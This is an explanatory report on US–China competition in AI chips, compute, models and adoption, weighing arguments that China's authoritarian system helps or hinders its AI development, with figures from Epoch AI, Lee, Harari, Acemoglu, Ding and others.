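# Competition between the United States and China over computing power and AI applications

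## What is being compared: computing power, applications and political systems

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete to build the most capable AI models and to obtain the chips those models need, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Some people think China's political institutions help it develop or deploy AI because they are authoritarian. This report calls this view the authoritarian advantage claim. Others think those institutions hold China back or make little difference.

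Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, especially China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and getting no clear answer. This is partly because people who say "ahead" may mean ahead in chips, models or customers.

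### Training and running a model

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. To train a model, a developer runs examples through it and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. It takes weeks or months and requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts. In the second stage, post-training, the developer refines the model on narrower material, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

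Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, that post-training, the second stage, would grow from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67% to 7%.

Inference means running a finished model, which happens each time someone asks it a question. It also needs more computing power than it once did, because many current models produce a long series of intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. While a chip is being used for inference, it is not available for training. Developers in a country short of chips can therefore run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

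Both jobs require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, which AI chips do in parallel and ordinary processors do far too slowly. An AI chip has two main parts: a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory beside the die that supplies data fast enough to keep up with it. Very few companies can make either. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the HBM, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines. This concentration gives governments a few points where they can cut off supply. The US government uses these points in its export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that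 make them.

### What H100-equivalents measure

Compute means the computing power available to train and run AI models. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), equal to the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, bases the conversion on the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform each second at its peak:

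H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). A million Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, equal about half a million H100e.

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications. Its largest omission is memory. A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before using them, and the 950DT's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic, is about the same as the H100's. The Huawei chip is therefore equivalent to half an H100 on tasks limited by arithmetic but to about a whole one on tasks limited by memory. Inference involves both kinds of work. Processing the user's prompt is heavy on arithmetic, while generating the answer piece by piece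 is heavy on memory because the chip reads the weights repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) puts Nvidia's B300 at almost seven times the 950DT's peak arithmetic performance but only twice its memory bandwidth. Growth rates also depend on the measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a finding that capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times.

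Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalent (H100e) rating implies, because programmers have had far longer to refine CUDA, the software for Nvidia's chips, than CANN, Huawei's counterpart. Chips also spend part of their time idle. Developers link tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and the chips' arithmetic units stand idle while data travels between them. Some chips in the count may not be running at all, because Epoch AI counts them on delivery and installation takes time. Corrections of this size could reverse a small difference in H100e between two countries, but not a tenfold one.

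A country's total computing power also depends on whether one counts the chips located there, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Chinese developers have rented chips in data centers abroad.

### Compute, the best models and use

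Compute is an input to AI development. The output is usually measured by frontier models, which are the most capable models in existence at a given time. The level needed to qualify keeps rising, and a frontier model of early 2025 is ordinary now. Analysts therefore often express the gap between countries as a capability lag, the time one country's best model takes to reach the level another country's best had already reached.

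More compute generally produces a better model, but the relation is loose. A talented team can do more with the same chips, and a developer can shorten the work by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ostrovsky (2026) interviewed Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, for the *Time* article *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*. Heim expects that the gap between American and Chinese models would be bigger without distillation.

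Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and government. A country can do well at it with models somewhat behind the best, or with another country's models. This is clearest with open-weight models, whose parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. If a company in Ohio runs Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model on Nvidia chips in a Virginia data center, the model is Chinese, while the compute and the diffusion are American. With closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service, the model, compute and diffusion are more often in the same country.

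Measuring diffusion is harder than counting chips. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, told Ostrovsky that revenue is the best metric because people pay for what they find useful. But revenue misses what they use for free, including a good deal of open-weight AI. Heim thinks nobody has the data for the best metrics.

### What makes China's system authoritarian

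The Chinese Communist Party does not permit other parties to compete for power, and voters cannot remove it. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties around the world, gave China 9 points out of 100 in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Freedom House's *China* describes tight party control over the state bureaucracy, the media, online speech, universities and businesses. Some of the powers that come with one-party rule could matter for AI, though the low score by itself does not explain anything about AI.

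China's courts are not independent. Communist Party committees supervise judges, prosecutors and police together, so a company or citizen with a complaint against the authorities has no neutral body to take it to. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and security agencies, and its National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. American police also obtain company data, but a company in the United States can contest the demand before a judge who does not answer to the same party as the police.

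China censors AI directly. Since 2023 regulators have required providers of public chatbots to keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Communist Party members in private firms also form party organisations, which company law requires the firms to accommodate. Executives know that officials can create difficulties for a business that ignores their wishes.

Much of what the Chinese government does to support AI is not on this list. Democracies also subsidise industries, publish technology plans and pay for research, so these policies are not authoritarian just because a one-party state adopts them.

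### The companies and the course of the rivalry

On both sides companies, rather than government laboratories, build the leading models.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei, Alibaba (through its subsidiary T-Head) |
| Chip fabrication | Mostly TSMC, of Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron, with SK Hynix and Samsung, of South Korea | CXMT |
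| Large data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai |

The United States relies on allies for chip fabrication and memory. China's large technology groups can fund AI from their other businesses. By contrast, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai make no profit and depend on new releases to raise money, as the Hindustan Times reported in *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

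In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan to make China the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. On January 20, 2025 DeepSeek, until then a little-known company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model good enough that industry watchers called its release a "Sputnik moment". In January 2026 the US loosened its controls to allow sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's less advanced chips, but China has in effect blocked imports of it to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that makes it much harder for Chinese companies to rent remote access to Nvidia's best chips in countries such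 as Malaysia.

### Three questions for any claimed advantage

People who argue that authoritarian states have an advantage in AI tend to start from something China has in abundance and use it to predict who will lead. This reasoning can fail in many ways, but asking three questions reveals most of the errors.

Qian argues that outsiders often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the overall situation. A target in a government plan shows what officials want, and may even mean that China lacks it.

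China's advantages do not necessarily come from authoritarian rule. China has some 1.4 billion people and the world's largest manufacturing sector, and it would have both under an elected government. Other supposed advantages come from policies that a democracy could also adopt. The 2017 plan describes China's "unique advantage" as accumulated technology and data, huge demand for applications and an open market, none of which requires a one-party state. It also credits the socialist system with the power to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", which is a claim about the regime. Establishing such a claim requires finding a step that works only because no court can stop it, no newspaper can expose it or no voter can punish it. Comparing countries also helps to test such claims. Taiwan and South Korea, both democracies, lead the world in fabricating AI chips and making the memory for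 them, so excellence in advanced manufacturing cannot depend on authoritarian rule.

An advantage that comes from authoritarian rule can be real but limited to an earlier period of AI. The 2017 plan listed voice and visual recognition among the fields in which China led the world. Competition has since moved to general-purpose models and agents, and a lead in recognising faces need not carry over to building models that write software.

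China has cheap electricity and generates about twice as much power as the United States. Miller regards energy as the input on which the United States is least competitive. Qian points out that industry consumes almost two-thirds of China's supply, which reduces the advantage but does not eliminate it. The advantage's link to authoritarian rule is much less certain. A country with that much industry needs a huge grid under any government, and democracies can build power stations too. Authoritarian rule would explain only the extra speed, if any, that officials gain because residents cannot sue them or vote them out. According to Qian, abundant power helps China run less efficient chips today but cannot replace the advanced ones it lacks. Ostrovsky notes that ready access to energy could become critical if China's stock of chips grew, whether through looser export controls or more domestic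 production.

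## The case that authoritarian rule helps China develop AI

Researchers have usually expected authoritarian rule to harm innovation, because censorship restricts information and repression makes scientists cautious. People who think AI is an exception offer five main arguments, which concern the data China collects, the software its police buy, the resources the state can direct, the local opposition it can ignore, and the orders it can give to officials and companies. Each argument could be right even if the other four were wrong.

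### Data from surveillance and weak privacy law

The oldest argument is that authoritarian rule gives AI companies more data to train on, which usually improves their models. Authoritarian governments watch their citizens more closely than democracies do, and weak privacy law lets companies collect and combine records that foreign competitors could not. If the government also shares its own records with those companies, they can train on data nobody else has. This will lead to better AI only if the extra data helps more than whatever their competitors have instead, such as better researchers.

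Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AI had passed from an age of discovery, which favoured brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation. In this new age, as Fortune (2018) put it in a review, engineers need only be competent. "If data is the new oil, China is the new OPEC," Lee said in a remark that Stanford Engineering reported. In a talk soon after the book came out, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent. He said it also knew three to four times as much about each user, because Chinese people used their phones for everything from hiring bicycles to paying taxes. By his estimate, this gave the Chinese company roughly ten times as much data.

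That tenfold lead comes from China's large population and the popularity of mobile payments, and hardly any of it from authoritarian rule. Lee thought Americans cared more about privacy, but he added that Chinese consumers were beginning to ask for it and that selling personal data was already a crime in China.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari presented a version of this argument that depends on coercion, as a warning, in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Dictatorships gather information in one place, and in the twentieth century nobody could process it there fast enough to make good decisions. Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one, and says AI may remove the handicap. He argues that a government that ignores privacy and puts all its information on a billion people into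 one database will get much better algorithms than one with partial information on a million. If it also ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical records, he says, it would gain an immense advantage in medical research. His claim is also broader than Lee's, since he expects centralised states to become more efficient in general, not only at building AI.

### Whether data or ideas matter more

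In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) of the University of Bremen tried to weigh the benefits of the data against the harms of political control. Their framework has three actors: the regime, the public and technology companies. The regime uses repression, censorship, surveillance and public spending to stay in power. Some of these tools affect AI research in two opposite ways.

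The harm comes through information and motivation. Censorship works like a tax on information. In 2013, Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited access to the domestic internet and $14.50 for unlimited access to the worldwide web. Surveillance can also make people less creative. In psychological experiments, people lost interest in a task when they thought an observer wanted to evaluate or control them, and became more interested when they thought the observer wanted to help. Karpa and colleagues borrow the image of a maze with many exits, where someone who expects an evaluation rushes to the nearest exit, while someone absorbed in the maze may find a more elegant way out. Close supervision may therefore produce more research but fewer original ideas.

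Publication counts from 2015 to 2019 fit this prediction. Thirteen of the 20 institutions with the most AI papers were Chinese, but only one of the 20 with the most papers in selective journals was. The pattern could have other explanations, such as how recently China had expanded its research. Karpa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested the hypothesis comprehensively.

The benefit comes from data. Surveillance produces large datasets, which the regime can give to companies as a kind of subsidy. The companies use them to improve their products, including surveillance tools, and the better tools collect more data. Loose rules on data sharing also help. Alibaba's Zhima credit score, for instance, drew on government records and the transactions of more than half a billion users of the company's payment service.

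Which effect is larger depends on what AI research needs next. Karpa and colleagues thought the United States might keep its lead if progress required another idea as important as deep learning (neural networks with many layers), but that China might well overtake it if progress came mostly from feeding more data to existing methods. They did not predict which would happen. They also found that the benefit had so far been mostly limited to surveillance technology. In driverless cars, speech recognition and robotics, Chinese researchers often had less or worse data than Americans or Europeans, because local governments gained nothing by sharing theirs and feared getting into trouble if they did.

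### The police as a customer

The second argument is about demand rather than data. An authoritarian government can fall to an uprising even if it cannot lose an election, so it has a lasting reason to buy technology that helps prevent uprisings. Purchases by police and other domestic security agencies give AI companies income before they have many private customers. Chinese central and local governments spent $2.1 billion on surveillance cameras between 2016 and 2020, according to an investigation by the magazine ChinaFile that Karpa and colleagues cite.

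A company with a police contract can hire engineers and develop software that it later adapts for banks or shops. If the software also helps the police suppress protest, the regime becomes more secure and keeps buying. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford research center's summary of a study of facial-recognition companies, calls this mutual support between political control and innovation "AI-tocracy." Police in democracies buy cameras and software too, so this is an argument about authoritarian rule only if fear of unrest makes the Chinese police buy more than they otherwise would, and the work teaches companies something they can use elsewhere.

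### Money, land and electricity for one goal

AI development now requires chips, data centers and power stations on a scale that few organisations can arrange alone. According to the third argument, a one-party state can pursue a goal for decades, because no election will bring in opponents who drop it, and can steer banks, local governments and state companies towards it. It should therefore get the chips, data centers and power stations it needs sooner than a country that waits for investors to see a profit.

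China's leaders make this argument themselves, though they describe the system as socialist rather than authoritarian. In February 2026 President Xi Jinping told entrepreneurs, researchers and officials that the country should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of reporting by the New York Times. The 2017 AI plan contains the same idea in almost the same words. In January 2026 Xi asked ministers for a "whole-of-nation" approach, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026), but he also warned provincial governments against reckless spending.

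The party newspaper Global Times (2026) used the phrase "institutional advantages" in an August article about new data centers in Inner Mongolia. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told the newspaper that the government had drawn up a plan and laid the backbone of a national computing network, and that private companies had then invested their own money. The article also credits advantages that aren't institutional, namely the region's cool, dry climate and its wind and solar power. Another Global Times article, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), describes Kimi K3, a model built by the private company Moonshot, as a member of the "China team".

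Much of the money moves through guidance funds, investment funds that government sets up to steer capital into chosen industries. Enikos cites economists' estimates that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

Lee thought the government's endorsement of AI mattered more than its funding. As far as he knew, the State Council had attached no money to its 2017 plan, yet banks became more open to buying AI software after reading it, and the companies he invested in sold a lot more. An earlier campaign to encourage entrepreneurship had changed people's attitudes to risk. Before it, he had to persuade the parents and fiancées of recruits that a job at a start-up was respectable. Lee also thought China tolerated failure better. In a passage of his book quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, he contrasts an American political system that "aggressively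 punishes missteps or waste" with a Chinese approach that rewards investment and adoption. This point is more closely tied to authoritarian rule than the others, because a Chinese official who backs a failed project does not have to face voters.

Some Western socialists admire how the Chinese system spends money on AI. *Beyond profits* (2026), published in the American Marxist newspaper Workers World, contrasts a Chinese commitment of $295 billion for data centers over five years with the about $765 billion that four American companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. By these figures China is spending far less, but the newspaper argues that public planning serves long-term development and benefits more people.

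OpenAI regards the same power as a threat. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) listed China's "ability to quickly marshal resources" as an authoritarian state first among the country's strategic advantages. The resources it named were data, energy, technical talent and the money China needs to develop its own chips. Researchers at the think tank RAND take a milder view in *Full Stack* (2025), which attributes most of the growth of Chinese AI to private companies but predicts that state support will help them compete and keep China in at least a close second place.

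### Projects that nobody can block

A large data center can raise electricity bills, consume a lot of water and disturb its neighbors with noise. Americans who object can vote against the officials who approved it, sue, or ask their state legislature for a moratorium. Chinese residents have much weaker versions of these options, if they have them at all. Developers in China should therefore finish sooner and abandon fewer projects, even when the funding is entirely private. Of the five arguments, this one is tied most closely to authoritarian rule, because a country cannot stop people from voting or suing over data centers and remain a democracy.

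American technology executives respond to local opposition to AI data centers by warning that China will win if such resistance slows construction, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports in *Democracy vs. data centers*. She cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their communities, and counts at least 11 states where lawmakers have proposed moratoria. Zhang agrees that Chinese developers meet little institutional resistance but doubts that this has given China a decisive edge.

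Electricity is the most common example. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* contrasts a Chinese "engineering state" with an American "lawyerly society". According to the essay, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. It also reports that China has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none. The essay describes its author's former view that the engineering state was better placed to win in the long run if it could overcome its shortage of computing power. In an interview for Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, explicitly credited China's authoritarian structure with its rapid progress on energy.

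Other executives extend the argument from construction to regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), he complained that American states might produce 50 new regulations while Beijing subsidised energy for companies that used Chinese chips. OpenAI counted 781 proposed state AI bills in its submission, and said copyright was also a handicap because Chinese developers were unlikely to respect foreign owners' rights over training data. Both companies would gain from lighter American rules, which OpenAI requested in the same document, so their argument may be right but needs evidence beyond the executives' word. Huang's examples are also policies that a democracy could adopt.

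### Orders to adopt AI and to help the military

The last argument is that authoritarian rule can speed up the adoption of AI. A country benefits from AI only when people use it, and adoption can be slow where each hospital, factory and ministry decides for itself. The Communist Party can set targets for all of them and judge officials by the results. Jim VandeHei's Axios article *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) cites the government's goal of integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. He writes that if China caught up in models and chips, it would be far better placed than the United States to "instantly impose and roll it out across society". According to TechRadar, Xi has been more cautious, telling ministers that the adoption of AI tools should suit local conditions and not follow a uniform order.

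The military part of the argument relies on the state's power over companies. Through its policy of military-civil fusion, China aims to draw civilian firms and universities into military work and make commercial technology available to its armed forces. Without independent courts, a Chinese developer could hardly refuse a military request, whereas an American company can decline a contract. The Chinese military should therefore get the best civilian models sooner. OpenAI comes close to this argument. It warns that the party could compel DeepSeek to alter its models to cause harm or to hand over users' data, and it says that China has ambitious targets for AI in administration, security and the military. But its warning about compulsion concerns the safety of foreign users. The case for a military advantage also assumes that companies do useful work under compulsion.

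### Invention, deployment and the change of era

People who make these arguments disagree about how much they prove. Lee claimed an advantage for China only in applying AI. He told a conference in November 2018 that the global race was about "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better" (Fortune 2018). He estimated that the United States had ten times as many of the very best researchers and would probably lead again if another breakthrough came. VandeHei's claim is also about deployment, and it is conditional, since he puts American frontier models about half a year ahead. Karpa and colleagues go further, allowing that China could come to lead in cutting-edge research if data turned out to matter more than ideas. The belief is often vaguer in Washington. Qian describes a worry there that China has some "secret advantage" that the usual tests of models miss.

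The arguments about data and police demand predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made large language models widely known. In 2018, Lee said that deep learning needed a huge amount of data from a single domain, such as faces or loans, and that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, translation, computer vision and drones were Chinese. At the time, a police force with millions of cameras had exactly the data a developer wanted. The same footage is far less useful to developers of language models, which learn mostly from text. In his forecast, Lee also assumed that no second breakthrough would follow deep learning soon, and he conceded that this "may very well be wrong".

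An example in Harari's own essay casts early doubt on his premise. In 2017 AlphaZero, a Google program, taught itself chess in four hours by playing against itself, without learning from any human games, and then beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Owning a database of every game ever played would have given a rival no advantage over AlphaZero.

By contrast, the arguments about resources and local opposition have become more prominent since 2025, as companies have struggled to find enough electricity and sites for their data centers. These arguments do not depend on what kind of data a model needs, and would apply to almost any technology that requires a lot of construction.

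## The opposing views: political control holds China back, or regime type matters little

The claim of an authoritarian advantage has two kinds of critics. Some think one-party rule damages innovation, so China has done well in AI despite its government and will struggle once it has less to copy. Others think the type of government matters little, and that chips, capital, market size and skill at spreading technology decide the outcome. These views also compete with each other, because if a shortage of chips accounts for the whole gap between Chinese and American models, censorship can't account for any of it.

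### Extractive institutions and the limits of copying

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make the best-known argument that autocracy harms innovation in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). They call institutions inclusive if they spread power widely, protect property and let newcomers compete, and extractive if a narrow elite runs the economy largely for its own benefit. An extractive state can grow fast for decades by adopting foreign technology. Once it has little left to adopt, it has to innovate, which means letting new companies ruin established ones. The elite has reason to prevent this because the new companies' owners might become political rivals.

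In *'Why Nations Fail'*, a 2012 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, Acemoglu compared China with the Soviet Union, which adopted Western industrial methods and then stalled in the 1970s. His interviewer, Marshall Ingwerson, reported that Acemoglu and his co-author expected Chinese wealth per person to level off at less than half of America's. China is still well below that level, so the forecast has not yet been tested. *The Irresistible Charm of Authoritarian Growth*, a passage from their book, adds that property rights in China are not entirely secure.

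Insecure property rights matter for AI because companies spend heavily for years before they make a profit. An owner who expects officials to seize the profits, or to cripple a company that becomes too powerful, will invest less, stay small or build the business abroad. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, less than two weeks after Jack Ma, who controlled it, publicly criticised them. Researchers can also leave, and the best find it easiest to get jobs elsewhere. But scientists also leave India, a democracy, for better pay and laboratories, so emigration alone does not show that political control drives researchers away.

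Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* goes further and claims that every industrial revolution so far began under advanced democratic capitalism. History does not support this. Only a small minority of British men could vote in 1800, and Germany led the world in chemicals under an emperor whose ministers did not answer to parliament. But both countries had fairly reliable courts and property law, which may matter more to investors than elections do.

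### Whether China has stopped copying

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory allows for China to catch up. Only sustained Chinese innovation at the frontier would count against it, and the two economists now judge the evidence differently.

After DeepSeek released R1, Acemoglu conceded in an article reprinted by the Taipei Times (2025) that the model seemed to challenge his view, but he thought it far from conclusive. All of DeepSeek's basic methods came from the United States, he wrote, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. DeepSeek had combined them better than American companies did, which he called a success in engineering. It had also grown out of a hedge fund, while most Chinese AI companies worked for the government or with its money. Acemoglu wondered whether it would stay as creative now that it was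 famous. He also criticized the American industry, where every leading company had made the same bet on ever larger models, which suggests that inclusive institutions had not produced much variety.

Robinson (2024), in *Economic History in the era of Chinese Economic Growth*, has more doubts about the theory. He judges it likely that China had by then moved from catching up to innovating at the frontier in at least some key technologies. He suspects that economists lack the right framework for China because they built their theories from European history. He hypothesizes that a Confucian tradition of merit and self-improvement may serve some of the functions that elections and courts serve in Western countries, though this would be hard to test.

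Acemoglu's warning against reading too much into one company is less convincing now. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen has become popular with leading Silicon Valley companies and that Moonshot's Kimi competes with the best closed American models on capability tests. But Acemoglu mainly doubted whether Chinese researchers would come up with game-changing methods of their own, and test scores cannot settle that. His position is hard to disprove because it counts any other Chinese success as catching up.

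### Party control over research

Researchers can look for damage more directly in universities. In *Power and the Direction of Research*, Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou (2022) gathered publications from 1990 to 2019 from the social science departments of 109 leading Chinese universities. They used software to measure how closely each academic's work resembled that of the department's leaders. When a new leader took office, academics began to shift towards the leader's topics almost at once. The increase in similarity was 81% of the normal similarity between two randomly chosen colleagues.

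Communist Party secretaries had a stronger effect than department chairs, although few secretaries were leading scholars, so the academics were probably following power rather than good ideas. Citations fell when a less productive researcher replaced a more productive one as leader and rose when the reverse happened, which means that the hierarchy magnified the leader's judgement, whether good or bad.

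Acemoglu and colleagues found no such shift in Singapore's universities, and took this as a sign that Chinese politics was responsible. Yet one party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the difference may come from how the two countries run their universities, which an authoritarian government could change without giving up power. Social scientists also work on subjects that matter greatly to the Chinese Communist Party. An engineer at a private AI company may have more freedom, so the result does not transfer directly to AI.

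### Bad information at the top

Democratic governments learn about their mistakes from voters, courts and journalists. Autocrats have to rely more on statistics, and officials whose careers depend on those statistics have a motive to falsify them. *Juking the Stats* examines this problem in China. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models another reason autocrats are poorly informed. In its model, repression protects a ruler for the moment but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more mistakes.

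In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI can make this worse. If police train a program on arrest records to find likely dissidents, it will reproduce their existing suspicions and make them look objective. In a democracy, people wronged by such a program can force a correction by protesting or suing, but in an autocracy nobody points out the prejudices it shares with officials. Technology also does not remove the motive to hide bad news. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases, but when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials did not use it and punished the doctor who first reported the outbreak.

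The essay was partly a reply to Harari, who expected AI to solve dictatorships' problems with information. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, later described its arguments as "plausibility claims" and cited a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Because Chinese users avoid writing things that might get them into trouble, a model trained on their posts has few examples of the dissent that censors want it to catch. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved its accuracy, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. At least for this task, Harari was wrong to assume that the government with the biggest database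 gets the best algorithm.

*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how text from democracies helps autocracies build better tools for repression, while censored text and propaganda affect AI built by companies in democracies. Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia backed by the Chinese government, has more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024). *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 countries and found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of those with less media freedom.

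This makes the data problem a weaker explanation of who leads in AI. American developers also train on Chinese text, and Chinese developers can train on text from abroad. The distortion appears in answers about politics, such as overly favorable ones about Mao, and there is no obvious reason why it should make a model worse at writing software.

A more capable model would not necessarily give rulers better information. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, use an example with a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats:

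- Threats correctly flagged: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- Innocent people wrongly flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police must either ignore most of the alarms or harass thousands of innocent people, which creates new grievances. Police in a democracy face the same problem, but an autocracy that searches the whole population for dissent faces it more often.

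These arguments concern how well a government rules with AI. Even if it does so badly, the country's companies could still build excellent models. Bad information would slow AI development itself if, for example, local officials misled leaders into funding the wrong chip factories.

### Spreading a technology rather than inventing it

In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects a "diffusion marathon", in which countries spread AI through their economies over decades, to matter more than an "innovation sprint" towards some decisive superhuman AI. He thinks the usual debate wrongly focuses on the sprint, because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The Soviet Union was a leader in electrical innovation, but by 1970 the United States had spread electricity more widely. Even in the United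 States, productivity rose only four decades after the first dynamo, because the gains depended on further inventions such as the steam turbine. On this view, it matters most whether a small business in Iowa or in the inland Chinese province of Qinghai can use AI.

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, presented to the US Senate, Ding (2023) used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He separated the indicators that measure invention from those that measure the capacity to spread technology.

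| Average world rank, 2020 (lower is better) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

Ding called the difference between China's two ranks a "diffusion deficit". He also found that 29 universities in China and 159 in the United States employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. The causes he emphasises are education, links between universities and companies, and openness to trade, all of which either a one-party state or a democracy could improve or neglect. Ding thinks the Trump administration has done far more to damage than to help America's ability to spread AI.

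The figures predate ChatGPT and depend on how Ding sorted the indicators. In the same testimony he put Chinese language models years behind, partly because of limits on free speech, and that gap has since shrunk to months. People also disagree about whether China is still slow to adopt AI. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* puts China ahead in bringing generative AI into business processes, while CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of adoption contradict each other. Ding limits his claim to long-run economic growth and accepts that being first may matter more for military power.

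Chinese policy is closer to Ding's marathon than to the sprint. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at any mental task.

The analyst Dan Wang reaches a similar conclusion about political systems for different reasons. His book *Breakneck* (2025) popularised the contrast between a Chinese engineering state and an American lawyerly society. Wang stresses the knowledge that workers gain by making things, which a country loses when its factories close. He does not attribute the ability to build to dictatorship, since the United States was also an engineering state until its lawyers turned to restraining government in the 1960s and 1970s. In China, treating society as an engineering problem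 also led to the one-child policy and the long Covid lockdowns. Wang therefore agrees with the critics of autocracy that unchecked power does great harm, but he does not infer that China will fall behind in technology.

### Compute, and two companies with opposite interests

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, treats compute as the most important input. In Anthropic's view, talent, data and better algorithms count for little without enough chips, and having more chips also helps researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead to the companies that design and make advanced chips and to export controls under three successive American administrations. It describes Chinese AI researchers as world-class and says that without the controls China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. That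 is hard to reconcile with the idea that autocracy prevents innovation, even though Anthropic regards Communist Party leadership in AI as a grave danger.

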